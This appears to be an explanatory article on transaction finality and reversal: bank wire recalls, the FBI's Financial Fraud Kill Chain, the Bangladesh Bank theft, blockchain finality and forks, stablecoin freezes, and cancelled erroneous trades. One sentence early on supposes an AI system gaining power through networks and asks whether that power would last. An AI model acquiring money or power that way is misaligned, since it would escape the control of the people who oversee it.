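# Undoing unwanted digital transactions: recalled payments, cancelled trades, frozen tokens and blockchain forks

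## What makes a digital transaction final, and who can undo it

Most money, most listed shares and all cryptocurrencies exist as entries in a ledger, which is a record of who holds how much. A payment lowers one entry and raises another. The record-keeper may be a bank, a stock market's clearing house, a company that issues tokens, or the many computer operators who jointly maintain a blockchain. Record-keepers can sometimes block, cancel or rewrite an entry, so someone who gains money over a network may not get to keep it.

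Whether a digital gain lasts once the record-keepers object matters to fraud victims and to traders who mistype a price. It also affects how much power an AI system could keep if it had gained that power only through networks, because its money, like anyone else's, would be recorded in ledgers that other people keep.

Finality is the point after which the rules of a payment or trading system no longer allow anyone to cancel a transaction from inside the system. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) define final settlement as "the irrevocable and unconditional transfer of an asset", or the discharge of an obligation. Finality does not bind courts and police in the same way, because they are outside the system.

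### Balances, shares and tokens as entries

A bank balance of $5,000 is the bank's record that it owes the customer $5,000. Banks hold accounts at the central bank, where they settle what they owe each other. *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), a chapter in the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, describes this two-tier arrangement as the result of a long evolution from coins and private notes to paper ledgers and then electronic book entries.

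Shares also moved from paper to computer records. In the late 1960s American brokers were moving so many paper certificates that theft and loss became a serious danger. In 1973 the industry set up the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which locks the certificates away and records changes of ownership by computer. According to DTC's *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026), DTC holds legal title to these shares through a partnership named Cede & Co., while the banks and brokers with accounts at DTC have a "beneficial interest", meaning the economic benefit of the shares. Each broker has a right to a proportion of the pooled shares, not to any particular share. An ordinary investor holds shares through a broker, as an entry in the broker's own books.

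So the registered holder, the person who benefits from the asset and the person who can change the entry need not be the same. With DTC, everyone has agreed to this arrangement, but a theft happens without the victim's consent. A fraudster with a pensioner's banking password can empty the account without having any right to the money, and the law may still treat the pensioner as entitled to it long after the entry has changed.

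A token is an entry on a blockchain, and the holder controls it with a private key, a long secret number used to produce digital signatures. The network checks that the signature matches the entry but cannot check who signed, so a thief with a copy of the key can move the tokens just as the owner could.

### A bank payment

Suppose a builder wires $50,000 to a supplier. The builder's bank deducts the money from the builder's account and sends a payment order to the Fedwire Funds Service, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers. The Federal Reserve moves $50,000 from the account it holds for the builder's bank to the one it holds for the supplier's bank, and passes on the order. The supplier's bank then credits the supplier.

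The payment becomes final in the middle of this chain, between the two banks. Under the Federal Reserve's *Commentary on Regulation J*, its official interpretation of the Fedwire rules, payment occurs when the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank or sends it the order, whichever comes first. The credit is "final and irrevocable when made". Federal law then requires the supplier's bank to make the money available for withdrawal by the next business day. A fraudulent supplier may therefore withdraw the money before the builder checks his statement.

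Even when a payment is irrevocable, the Federal Reserve keeps its own right to recover money under the law of mistake and restitution, which covers the return of what somebody received in error. Legal process and third parties' claims on the funds also survive. All of these are claims against whoever now has the money, and they don't reverse the transfer.

### A share trade

Suppose a fund buys 1,000 shares on a Monday. The exchange matches the fund's broker with a seller's broker and sends the details to the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), a sister company of DTC that receives trades from more than 50 American venues. According to NSCC's *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026), once NSCC has validated the trade, it guarantees the trade and steps between the two brokers. The seller's broker then owes shares to NSCC,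 and NSCC owes shares to the fund's broker.

NSCC then nets each broker's purchases against its sales. If the buyer's broker bought 1,000 of these shares for one client and sold 700 for another, it has only 300 to receive. Netting greatly reduces the number of transfers, but it makes a late cancellation awkward because the Monday purchase no longer has its own transfer of shares.

Since 28 May 2024, trades have normally settled one business day after they are made. On settlement day, DTC moves shares from the seller's broker to NSCC and from NSCC to the buyer's broker, and the money moves in a single net payment per firm at the end of the day. The two sides reach finality at different moments. For the seller's broker, delivery is final when the shares leave its account and enter NSCC's, and it will get its money even if the buyer's broker fails that afternoon. For the buyer's broker, delivery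 is final only once it is clear that NSCC has received payment or owes that broker money on balance. Until then, NSCC keeps ownership rights in the shares. DTC permits no reversals after the end-of-day settlement.

That leaves roughly a day between a trade and its settlement. A wire transfer has nothing comparable.

### A token transfer

Thousands of computers, rather than a single company, keep copies of a blockchain's ledger. To agree on which transfers happened and in what order, they group transfers into blocks, each containing a mathematical fingerprint of the block before it. Changing an old block therefore invalidates every later one.

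*Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, describes how the network processes a transfer of its currency, ether. The sender's wallet software signs the transfer with the private key and sends it to the network, where other computers check the signature and the balance and put the transfer in a queue. Every 12 seconds, Ethereum's software picks one validator at random to propose the next block. Validators are operators who have deposited at least 32 ether as a pledge of good conduct. Other validators check the proposed block and vote on it.

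An Ethereum transfer becomes final some time after it enters a block. Ethereum groups its 12-second slots into epochs of 32, each lasting about six and a half minutes and starting with a checkpoint. A checkpoint becomes final once validators holding two-thirds of all deposited ether have endorsed it and then endorsed the next one built on it. This normally takes two epochs, or about 13 minutes, plus whatever remained of the epoch when the transfer entered the block.

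Validators who help finalize a second, contradictory history lose their deposits. Finalizing a history takes the votes of validators holding two-thirds of all deposits, so any two groups that can do it must overlap by at least one-third. The validators in the overlap have voted for both histories, and the software can detect this and destroys their deposits. eth2book's *Technical Overview* says that conflicting finality therefore costs at least one-third of all the ether at stake, which makes a reversal possible but ruinous for those validators.

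Bitcoin has no such moment. Instead of validators, it has miners, who compete to solve a computational puzzle for the right to add a block, and the computers on the network follow the chain with the most work behind it. *Bitcoin*, the paper that proposed the currency, treats reversal as a race between an attacker and honest miners. If the attacker has a share q of the computing power and honest miners have a larger share p, the attacker's chance of ever catching up from z blocks behind is (q/p)^z, which shrinks quickly as z grows. After allowing for blocks the attacker might have mined in secret meanwhile, Nakamoto calculated how many blocks a recipient should wait for to push the risk below one in a thousand. Against an attacker with 10% of the power, five blocks are enough, which takes about 50 minutes at ten minutes a block. The wait rises to 24 blocks at 30% and to 340 blocks, or more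 than two days, at 45%.

Even an attacker who wins this race can take back only his own payments. He cannot take other people's coins, because the other computers reject any block containing a transfer without a valid signature. Moving coins without the key requires new rules, which the people who run the software must agree to install.

Many tokens are separate from the blockchain's own currency and are recorded in a smart contract, a program stored on the chain that every validator runs. The contract may contain little more than a table of addresses and balances, plus instructions for changing them. A company usually issues stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, and it can write into the contract a power to block particular addresses. An issuer with this power can freeze tokens at their new address even after the validators treat the transfer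 as final.

### Why payment systems want finality

Although reversals help victims, engineers and central banks have worked hard to rule them out because recipients need to be able to rely on the money they receive. A shopkeeper who might lose a payment next week has to wait before handing over the goods, or find out whether the customer is honest. Nakamoto complained about this: "With the possibility of reversal, the need for trust spreads." Reversals can also affect other people once the recipient has spent the money. If a builder's payment to a supplier is cancelled after the supplier has used it to pay wages, the wage payments may fail too.

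Something like this happened in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed. *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt Bank* (Norman, 2015) reconstructs the episode from the Bank of England's files. On 26 June, the German supervisor withdrew Herstatt's licence after heavy losses on foreign exchange. Herstatt was only the country's 35th biggest bank. But the banking day had ended in Germany and was still going in New York, and several banks that had already paid Herstatt in marks never received the dollars they were due in New York.

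New York's banks began to hold payments back until the accounts behind them were in credit, and for two or three days the clearing ran until one in the morning. To get payments moving again, their clearing house introduced a rule on 1 July that let a bank recall a payment until the morning of the next business day. A European bank that received dollars on a Tuesday therefore could not count on them until Wednesday. Some continental banks responded by sending sterling payments that they, too, could recall if the dollars failed to arrive. London's clearing banks refused to accept these, and in mid-July their chairman telexed New York to ask for the old arrangements back. Schroders, a London merchant bank, reported that raising six-month deposits now took half a day instead of five minutes.

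There were strikingly few recalls. Charles Coombs of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York counted two or three a day, all from small banks. The possibility of recall seems to have done damage by itself, but it is hard to say how much. Lenders that July also had good reason to fear another bank failure, and Schroders blamed Herstatt itself. Over the next three decades, the authorities and the industry built systems that settle each payment immediately. For currency trades they added CLS Bank, which settles one side of a trade only if the other side settles too.

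Fraud victims bear part of the cost of finality, because a rule that lets an honest supplier rely on the money he receives protects a thief's money equally.

### Cancelling, freezing, taking back, compensating and editing

News reports tend to call every response to a bad transaction a "reversal", though there are at least five different kinds. Suppose the builder's $50,000 went to a thief.

Cancelling a payment voids it under the system's own rules and puts both parties back where they were before. This is the cleanest remedy, but it is generally available for the shortest time because it ends once the payment is final. In some services that it does not guarantee, however, such as processing mutual-fund orders, NSCC keeps the right to reverse a credit if the paying side fails to pay. If NSCC misses that day's settlement, it may debit the recipient in the next one.

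A freeze stops the thief from spending the money but does not give it to the builder, who may wait years for a court or an issuer to decide who gets it. Freezing matters so much because it can work even after a transaction is final, but it works only while the money is somewhere a cooperative record-keeper can reach.

Taking money back, or clawback, means a second transfer in the opposite direction. The first one stays on the books. Somebody has to find the recipient, who must still have the money and must either agree to return it or lose in court. (A bank's "recall" of a settled wire is usually a request for this, despite the name.)

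Compensation pays the victim with somebody else's money instead of taking it back from the thief. Under American law, a consumer who sends a remittance abroad may in some cases cancel it and demand a refund. The Federal Reserve notes that the sending bank must pay this refund even where it has no right to reverse the underlying Fedwire order. The bank then bears the loss unless it can recover the money elsewhere.

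The last possibility is to edit the ledger itself, outside its ordinary rules. A blockchain's operators can discard recent blocks, which erases every transaction in them, including lawful ones. They can also install software that changes chosen balances but leaves the old blocks in place, as most of Ethereum's community did in 2016 after the theft from The DAO, an investment fund. Participants who reject the change can keep using the old version, which results in two ledgers.

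Repaying the victim and taking the money from the thief are separate outcomes, and a recovery rate may reflect only one of them. If a bank refunds every customer, the customers' recovery rate is 100%, even though the thieves may still have all the money. A permanent freeze leaves the thief with nothing he can use, but it doesn't return anything to the victim.

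## Recalling a fraudulent bank transfer

Someone who wants money back from a settled bank transfer generally has to ask for it. Suppose a thief gets into a supplier's email and sends a builder new bank details. The builder wires $50,000 to that account on Tuesday to pay an invoice, and on Thursday the supplier calls to ask where the money is. The transfer became final on Tuesday, so the builder's bank can't cancel it alone, but it can send a recall, which asks the thief's bank to return whatever is left.

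Investigators call this kind of fraud business email compromise. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* records 24,768 complaints about it to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of just over $3 billion. The invoice may be genuine apart from the account number, so the victim may notice nothing until the real supplier complains.

### How a recall proceeds

The builder starts with his own bank, since the thief's bank is unlikely to discuss a customer's account with a stranger. His bank sends a cancellation request that identifies the payment and gives a reason for the recall.

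Banks in different countries usually send the request over Swift, a network that carries payment messages between banks but doesn't hold their money. Oracle's *SWIFT Stop and Recall (gSRP) Support*, a manual for banking software, lists the standard messages as camt.056 for the request and camt.029 for the reply. The request includes a reason code, such as FRAD for fraudulent origin or DUPL for a duplicate payment. The reply is "cancelled", "pending" or "rejected". Another Oracle manual, *SWIFT gpi*, lists codes that explain the reply, including one for a closed account and one for a bank's refusal to cancel.

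An international payment often passes through several banks, because the first and last may hold no accounts with each other. A recall can work very well while the payment is in transit. According to Swift's *Stop payments in flight and recall the funds quickly*, the sending bank notifies a central tracker, which follows each payment along the chain. The network then blocks further processing and forwards the request to the bank that currently has the payment, which can send the funds back.

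Once the thief's bank has credited the thief, the same message is only a request for the return of the funds. Swift's *Stop and Recall API* leaves this to "existing market practices", meaning the banks have to work it out between themselves.

The thief's bank now looks at the account. Suppose $30,000 has already gone and $20,000 remains. The bank can usually hold the $20,000 while it asks its customer to explain the payment. The customer may not answer, or may send a forged invoice. The bank also has to consider that the builder could be lying. He could have received his timber, regretted the price and reported a fraud to avoid paying.

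Banks deal with this risk through an indemnity, a written promise by the builder's bank to cover any loss that the thief's bank suffers by returning the money. If the account holder later sues and proves that the $20,000 was his, the thief's bank pays him and the builder's bank reimburses it. The builder's bank will probably have asked the builder for a similar promise, which carries little risk for an honest victim but much more for a customer with a false story. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells victims to ask for a "Hold Harmless Letter or Letter of Indemnity" along with the recall, presumably because a missing letter can delay the return.

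If the thief's bank is satisfied, it sends back the $20,000 as a new payment. If it isn't, or if the money has gone, the builder has a dispute on his hands. He can sue the account holder, if he can find him, and he may try to sue a bank. New York Appellate Digest describes a case in which someone wired $300,000 to an account that fraudsters had set up. The appeal court allowed the victim to argue that the bank had a duty to enforce its own anti-fraud procedures. That only got the claim past its first hurdle. (A court can also order a bank to keep the money where it is in the meantime.)

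### Why the thief's bank can refuse

In the United States, the main law on wire transfers is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted. New York's version of the rule on recalls is in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025).

The sender can cancel a payment order without anyone's consent until the bank receiving the order accepts it, as long as the cancellation arrives in time for the bank to have a reasonable opportunity to act on it. The builder's own bank accepts his order by carrying it out, so he can cancel without consent only until it sends the wire. The thief's bank accepts the order it receives at the latest when the money arrives, which on Fedwire is almost immediately.

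Once a bank has accepted a payment order, cancelling it has no effect unless the bank agrees or a rule of the payment system allows it. Each bank in the chain must also get its own order to the next bank cancelled. Even if the builder's bank agrees to cancel, that doesn't help him unless the thief's bank agrees too.

Even if the thief's bank consents, a cancellation takes effect only if the payment was unauthorised or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid too much, or paid someone who had no right to the money. A payment system can't relax this restriction through its own rules. An order sent by a hacker is unauthorised, but the builder authorised his payment, so he would have to argue that he mistakenly paid someone with no right to the money. That seems a fair description of what happened, but the section doesn't mention payers deceived by a thief, and a cautious bank might want a court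 to decide.

When a cancellation takes effect, the thief's bank may recover from the thief what it has already paid him, as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows. This right is worth very little against a thief who has emptied the account and disappeared. A bank that agreed to cancel at that point would bear the loss itself, so in practice it will return only what remains in the account.

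Article 4A also explains part of the indemnity. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a sender who asks to cancel an order after the bank has accepted it owes the bank any losses and expenses caused by the request, including reasonable lawyers' fees, even if the cancellation fails. But the "sender" is whoever sent the order to that bank, which on Fedwire is the Federal Reserve, not the builder's bank. A separate indemnity letter gives the thief's bank a direct promise from the bank that wants the money back. The letter can also cover a foreign bank to which Article 4A doesn't apply.

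### The FBI's Financial Fraud Kill Chain

A bank may respond faster to the police than to a stranger. In August 2025 a group of home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a fraudster who had impersonated their lawyers. They reported it to their bank, and their real lawyers tried to contact the recipient's bank, without success. After the buyers complained to the FBI, its Recovery Asset Team asked the recipient's bank to freeze the money. The full amount was still in the account, and the bank put it on hold.

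The FBI set up this team in February 2018 and calls its procedure the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. When a complaint meets the team's criteria, the team sends the transaction details to a known contact at the recipient's bank and asks the bank to freeze the money. If the money has already moved and the team knows where it went, it can also ask the next bank to freeze it. For transfers abroad, the team works with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, FBI offices overseas and foreign police.

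The FBI gives these results for 2025. The attempted amount for transfers abroad is the total minus the domestic figure, and the averages are amounts divided by the number of incidents.

| | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen | Average theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% | $233,000 |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% | $1.02 million |
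| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% | $298,000 |

I would have expected a wider gap between domestic and international transfers.

 

A transfer abroad involves a second police force, a second legal system and often a different working day, yet the team froze about half the money. One likely reason is that the team probably hears about an international transfer only when someone has caught it early.

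The 58% freeze rate covers only the $1.16 billion that entered the Kill Chain, less than 6% of the roughly $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. The $679 million frozen was about 3% of all reported losses. The FBI received roughly a million complaints that year and recorded 3,900 Kill Chain incidents, or about one incident for every 260 complaints.

To get into the smaller group, a victim has to notice the fraud, report it quickly and know which bank received the money. The FBI alerts banks only "if certain reporting criteria are met". This favours companies that have wired a large sum and whose accountants notice a missing payment over people in long investment scams. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom the bureau contacted in 2025 to warn them, 78% didn't know they were being defrauded. Banks also can't freeze a victim's money once it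 has been converted to cryptocurrency, and complaints involving cryptocurrency made up $11.4 billion of the year's losses.

Older people benefit relatively little from the Kill Chain. Victims aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses, 37% of the total, but their cases made up only $65 million of the money in the Kill Chain, under 6%. The team froze about half of that $65 million.

So 58% greatly overstates a typical fraud victim's chances. But 3% understates how well a prompt recall works, because most of the $20.9 billion never reached the team. The 3% figure also leaves out recalls that banks settled between themselves.

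Neither figure measures money returned. The FBI's page on the domestic procedure labels its 61% a "Recovery Rate", but the sum behind it is the amount frozen. Returning frozen money can be complicated. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received over $1.3 million from an elderly home buyer in Missouri, and found wires from other victims in it. The account's owner was a victim too. A scammer had told him to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the recipient's bank questioned the new wire, and the Oregon bank issued a recall. The federal government still filed a forfeiture action, a court process for taking ownership of assets linked to crime, to recover $6.7 million.

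Thieves are also making the team's job harder by splitting up the money. In an account takeover, where a criminal gets control of the victim's bank account, the FBI has seen 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at different banks. Each bank then has to find and hold the money it received.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 hackers broke into the systems of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and sent payment orders in its name to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the bank kept dollars. *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2023), a ruling by the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, sets out the bank's account. In that account, the hackers sent 36 orders for nearly $1 billion between 8:55 and 10:30 on a Thursday evening in Dhaka, which was Thursday morning in New York.

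The New York Fed paid out $101 million and never carried out the other orders, so about nine-tenths of the money ordered needed no recall. Of the $101 million, $20 million went to a bank in Sri Lanka, which sent it back because the recipient's name was wrong, according to The Hindu's *Despatch from Dhaka*. The remaining $81 million reached four accounts in false names at a Manila branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC).

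The thieves benefited from the timing of the orders, which went out just as Bangladesh's Friday and Saturday weekend began. On Sunday, Dhaka was back at work but New York was closed. On Monday, New York reopened but Manila was closed for the Chinese New Year. All three cities were not open for business on the same day again until Tuesday 9 February, five days after the theft.

According to Bangladesh Bank's complaint, RCBC placed a hold on the accounts on Friday evening, but senior managers lifted it about 45 minutes later. On Monday, Bangladesh Bank sent messages over Swift asking RCBC to stop payment, but someone at RCBC had signed out of its Swift server on Sunday morning, and nobody signed back in until 9:11 a.m. on Tuesday. Head office then forwarded the messages to the branch, which had drained the accounts by 11:37 a.m., less than an hour later. RCBC placed a new hold at about 3:31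 p.m. and wrote to Bangladesh Bank that it had secured "the remaining proceeds". It returned $68,000 that month.

Bangladesh Bank says $58.2 million left the accounts during this period, more than 70% of what had reached Manila. These are allegations, which the judge had to take as true when deciding whether the case could continue. RCBC denies being part of any conspiracy, and the Inquirer's *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* reports that it has vowed to "defend the case vigorously". But if the times are right, the recall reached RCBC while most of the money was still there, and the bank failed to hold it.

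The money then went into Manila's casinos as pesos. Fortune (2016) reported that August that about $18 million of the $81 million had been recovered. The total is no higher ten years later. bdnews24 (2026), a Bangladeshi news site, reported in November that the Philippine government handed over about $15 million from a casino owner and that $66.4 million is still missing. Fortune's figure may include money that the authorities had secured but not yet returned. Counting the Sri Lankan payment, Bangladesh has recovered about a third of the $101 million.

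Litigation has not visibly added to that. Bangladesh Bank first sued in a federal court in Manhattan in 2019 and later moved to the state court. In January 2023 the judge refused to dismiss the case, finding that RCBC's use of bank accounts in New York gave the court jurisdiction. An appeal court later released several individual defendants. The parties were still taking evidence in April 2026, when The Financial Express' *Ex-BB chief Mansur to testify in NY court on April 10* (2026) reported that a former governor of Bangladesh Bank had flown to New York to give a deposition. That month the New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026) granted the 57th motion in the case, in which RCBC had asked to keep documents secret, partly because of Philippine bank secrecy law. The judge has not yet ruled on who owes the money.

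Bangladesh has also used its own courts. In September 2025 a Dhaka court ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, according to The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025). The court can't debit a bank in Manila, so enforcing the order depends on help from the Philippine authorities. The criminal case is also slow. Police had drafted charges against 64 people and organisations by June 2026, as Naya Diganta's *আতিউরসহ অভিযুক্ত ৬৪ জন* reported. On 25 November they missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time, and the court gave them until 30 December.

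### Instant payments and deliberate delays

In principle, Bangladesh Bank had days to recall its money. Instant payment systems can reduce that time to minutes. Britain's Faster Payments and the Federal Reserve's FedNow service move money between customers' accounts within seconds, at any hour of any day, and EU law gives banks ten seconds to complete an instant transfer in euros. That leaves almost no time to stop a payment before it arrives.

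The thief can use the same systems to move the money on, perhaps through a series of "money mules", people who let criminals use their accounts, sometimes without understanding what they are doing. Each transfer requires another request to another bank, which has to find the money and decide whether to hold it. Thieves can also move money on a Sunday night, when a bank's payment system is running but most of the staff who handle recalls may be off work.

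One response is to delay suspicious payments while the sending bank can still cancel them. Since October 2024, British law has allowed a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. Previously it had to deliver the money by the end of the next business day. The bank can use the extra time to speak to the customer or the police. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges that result.

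Delays by the receiving bank can also help. A bank that receives a FedNow payment can accept it without posting it to the customer's account while it investigates a suspicion. The money has moved between the banks, but the thief can't spend it yet.

These powers depend on somebody at a bank becoming suspicious. The builder's payment might not seem unusual, because he pays suppliers similar amounts every month. Scammers also coach victims on how to answer a bank's questions. Delaying every large payment would catch more fraud but also hold up house purchases and wages, so the law allows the longer delays only when there are specific grounds for suspicion.

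### Britain's reimbursement rule

Britain also makes banks refund many victims whether or not a recall succeeds. Since 7 October 2024, its Payment Systems Regulator has required them to reimburse people tricked by fraudsters into sending money by Faster Payments. The rule covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending bank normally has five business days to pay, though it can pause that period to investigate, and it can deduct up to £100. It can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but the negligence exception doesn't apply to vulnerable customers. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad.

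American law gives fraud victims less protection. Banks must generally refund consumers for electronic transfers that somebody else made without permission, but they have no general duty to refund a customer who was tricked into making the payment.

Suppose a British customer loses £20,000 and their bank waives the deduction. The bank refunds the full £20,000 and collects half of it from the bank that received the payment. Each bank has then lost £10,000, and the thief still has the £20,000.

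The split could still make fraud harder. Under the British rule, the bank that receives stolen money pays half the cost of every covered fraud that passes through its customers' mule accounts, which gives it a reason to find and close those accounts and to act quickly on a recall. Without the rule, it would have little financial reason to look for them, since the loss falls on another bank's customers.

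## Cancelling trades made at the wrong price

A stock exchange can cancel a trade without asking the person who profited from it, which no bank can do with a settled wire. Brokers agree to this power before they start trading there. American shares also take about a day to settle, so if the exchange acts before then, no shares or money have to be returned. It tells both brokers that the trade is void, and neither owes the other anything.

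Exchanges use this power sparingly, because the person on the other side of a bad trade has often done nothing wrong.

### What counts as a clearly erroneous trade

American exchanges can void trades that are "clearly erroneous". FINRA's *11891. General* defines these as trades with an obvious error in any term, such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

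A broker who tells FINRA only that he typed the wrong price may not get his trade cancelled, because brokers are responsible for the orders they enter. The decision usually depends on how far the price was from the market.

FINRA's power to void clearly erroneous trades doesn't extend to fraud, including what it calls "account intrusion". For example, a thief might get into a pensioner's brokerage account and use her savings to buy shares in a tiny company, pushing up the price of shares he already owns. Fraud may be excluded partly because an official can compare two prices in a few minutes but can't find out that quickly who was using the pensioner's password. She has to turn to her broker, the police or a court, so a theft can be much harder to undo than an honest mistake.

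### How a review works

On an exchange, the broker that made the bad trade normally has 30 minutes to ask for a review. Investors have to ask through a broker. If another market sent the order to NYSE Arca, a sister market of the New York Stock Exchange, Arca generally gives that market 30 more minutes, but never more than an hour after the trade.

FINRA handles trades in listed shares made off the exchanges, such as when a broker fills a customer's order from its own holdings. Under its rule *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a FINRA officer normally starts the review without a request. A broker can request a review only if a technical fault caused a trade outside the day's permitted price range, and the broker must certify that the fault was genuine.

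The officer compares the trade with a reference price, usually the last sale on any American market immediately before it. The trade is clearly erroneous if it differs from the reference price by at least these percentages:

| Reference price | Outside normal hours | In normal hours, for securities without price bands |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 20% | 10% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 10% | 5% |
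| Over $50 | 6% | 3% |

Suppose a stock last sold for $40 and somebody sells 1,000 shares at 6 p.m. in New York, outside the normal hours of 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The threshold is 10%, or $4, so the officer can void the sale if the price was $36 or below, or $44 or above. At $36.01, the sale stands, and the seller receives $3,990 less than at the last price.

The officer can also consider other facts, such as news about the company or a computer failure. If the company has just announced that its accounts were false, $34 may be a sensible price. The officer has no such discretion when five or more securities are involved within five minutes. The threshold is then 10% for all of them if there are five to 19, and 30% if there are 20 or more.

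The officer generally has to act within 30 minutes of learning about the trade or, in extraordinary circumstances, by the start of the next day's trading. FINRA then notifies the brokers, and the one disadvantaged by the ruling can appeal unless FINRA made the ruling jointly with an exchange. This exception probably rules out appeals after the largest disruptions. A broker that refuses to carry out a final decision breaks FINRA's conduct rules.

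FINRA can also void several days of trading if everyone misunderstood the same information about a share issue, but it can't void trades that have reached their settlement date. FINRA added this power in 2014, when shares took three business days to settle. They now take one, so FINRA usually can't void a Monday trade by Tuesday.

Even a prompt cancellation can hurt someone who has already acted on the trade. Suppose a buyer gets those 1,000 shares at $30 and resells them ten minutes later at $39. The officer voids the purchase, but the resale stands because it was close to the market price. The buyer now owes 1,000 shares that he doesn't have. If he has to buy them at $40, he loses $1,000 instead of making the $9,000 he expected.

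### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the prices of many American shares collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. So many buyers had withdrawn that the only bids left for some shares were ones that dealers had posted at absurdly low prices and never expected anyone to accept. Some shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, sold for a cent.

That evening the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. at prices at least 60% above or below the security's 2:40 price. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, according to the report American regulators published that September.

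The cutoff produced some odd results. If a stock was at $40 at 2:40, a panicked investor who sold at $16 got his shares back, while one who sold at $17 permanently lost $23 a share.

The rules at the time allowed this choice. The threshold for an event involving five or more stocks was normally 10%, but the exchanges could set a higher one. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) criticised the process as "not sufficiently clear or transparent". BATS, one of the exchanges, said that settling on the threshold had delayed the announcement of the cancellations. By then, firms could work out how much they would gain or lose at each possible threshold.

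The uncertainty also mattered during the crash. A trader who buys when others are selling helps to stop the fall, but he takes a serious risk if he doesn't know which of his purchases will be cancelled. He may resell some of the shares, or sell something else as a hedge, and then find that his purchase has been cancelled but his sale still stands.

In September 2010 the SEC approved the 30% threshold for events involving 20 or more securities, along with other limits on discretion. Some firms wanted further limits. Newedge, a broker, asked for "no-bust" zones, price ranges in which trades would normally be safe from cancellation. BlackRock, the asset manager, complained that the exchanges could still choose the reference price in some cases. Wellington Management wanted markets to prevent bad trades and to cancel them only in extraordinary circumstances. Knight Capital, a large trading firm,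 instead preferred general principles to numerical thresholds, especially for thinly traded stocks and stocks in the news.

### Knight Capital's $460 million mistake

The numerical thresholds worked against Knight two years later. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, its staff installed new trading software on seven of eight servers but not the eighth. Customers' orders then activated old code on that server. The code kept sending orders to the market because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough.

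Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. The SEC later found that 212 customer orders had led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost over $460 million.

Nobody seriously doubted that this was a mistake, but the New York Stock Exchange voided trades in only the six stocks whose price had moved at least 30% from the day's opening price. Most of Knight's trades stood because each was at a fairly ordinary price. The firm's loss was about 7% of the total value of its unwanted positions, which was enough to ruin it but far below the 30% threshold.

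Cancelling all the trades would have saved Knight at the expense of the people who had traded with it. Many of them couldn't have known they were trading with a malfunctioning computer, and some had presumably resold their shares already. Investors rescued Knight with $400 million a few days later, and it merged with a rival, Getco, the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

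Under American rules, a mistake can be obvious and very large without being "clearly erroneous". The firm that could have prevented the mistake therefore bears the loss, and everyone else can rely on trades made at plausible prices.

### How price bands replaced most reviews

Since 2013, American markets have done more or less what Wellington suggested. A system called limit up-limit down blocks trades outside a price range that moves with the market. For most large companies, the range is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a stock averages $40, it can trade between $38 and $42. If orders stay at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading, normally for five minutes, to give other buyers and sellers time to arrive.

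For several years, both systems applied during the day, and their limits could conflict. The review threshold for a $60 stock was 3%, or $1.80, while its price band could allow a move of 5%, or $3. A trade at $57.50 could therefore fall within the band and still be cancelled. FINRA (2022) proposed to end most daytime reviews, arguing that the bands could offer better protection because they prevent bad trades. Since October 2022, a daytime trade within the bands has stood except in a few listed situations.

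One exception covers bands that start from the wrong price. In FINRA's example, a company's shares close at $5 and the company then replaces every ten shares with one, so each new share should be worth $50. If the new shares open at $5 by mistake, the bands run from $4.50 to $5.50 and allow the mispriced trades. FINRA can then use $50 as the reference price and cancel those trades.

Another exception applies when there are no bands. The day's first bands normally depend on the opening auction price, but on 24 January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold opening auctions for more than 250 stocks. The Edge Singapore reported that the exchange would void trades that took place before the bands were set if their prices were too far from the reference price. The exchange later blamed a manual error in setting up its backup system.

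### Overnight trading from December 2026

Major American exchanges plan to offer overnight trading from Sunday 6 December 2026, mostly for overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The daytime price bands don't operate at night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers and a single order can move a price a long way.

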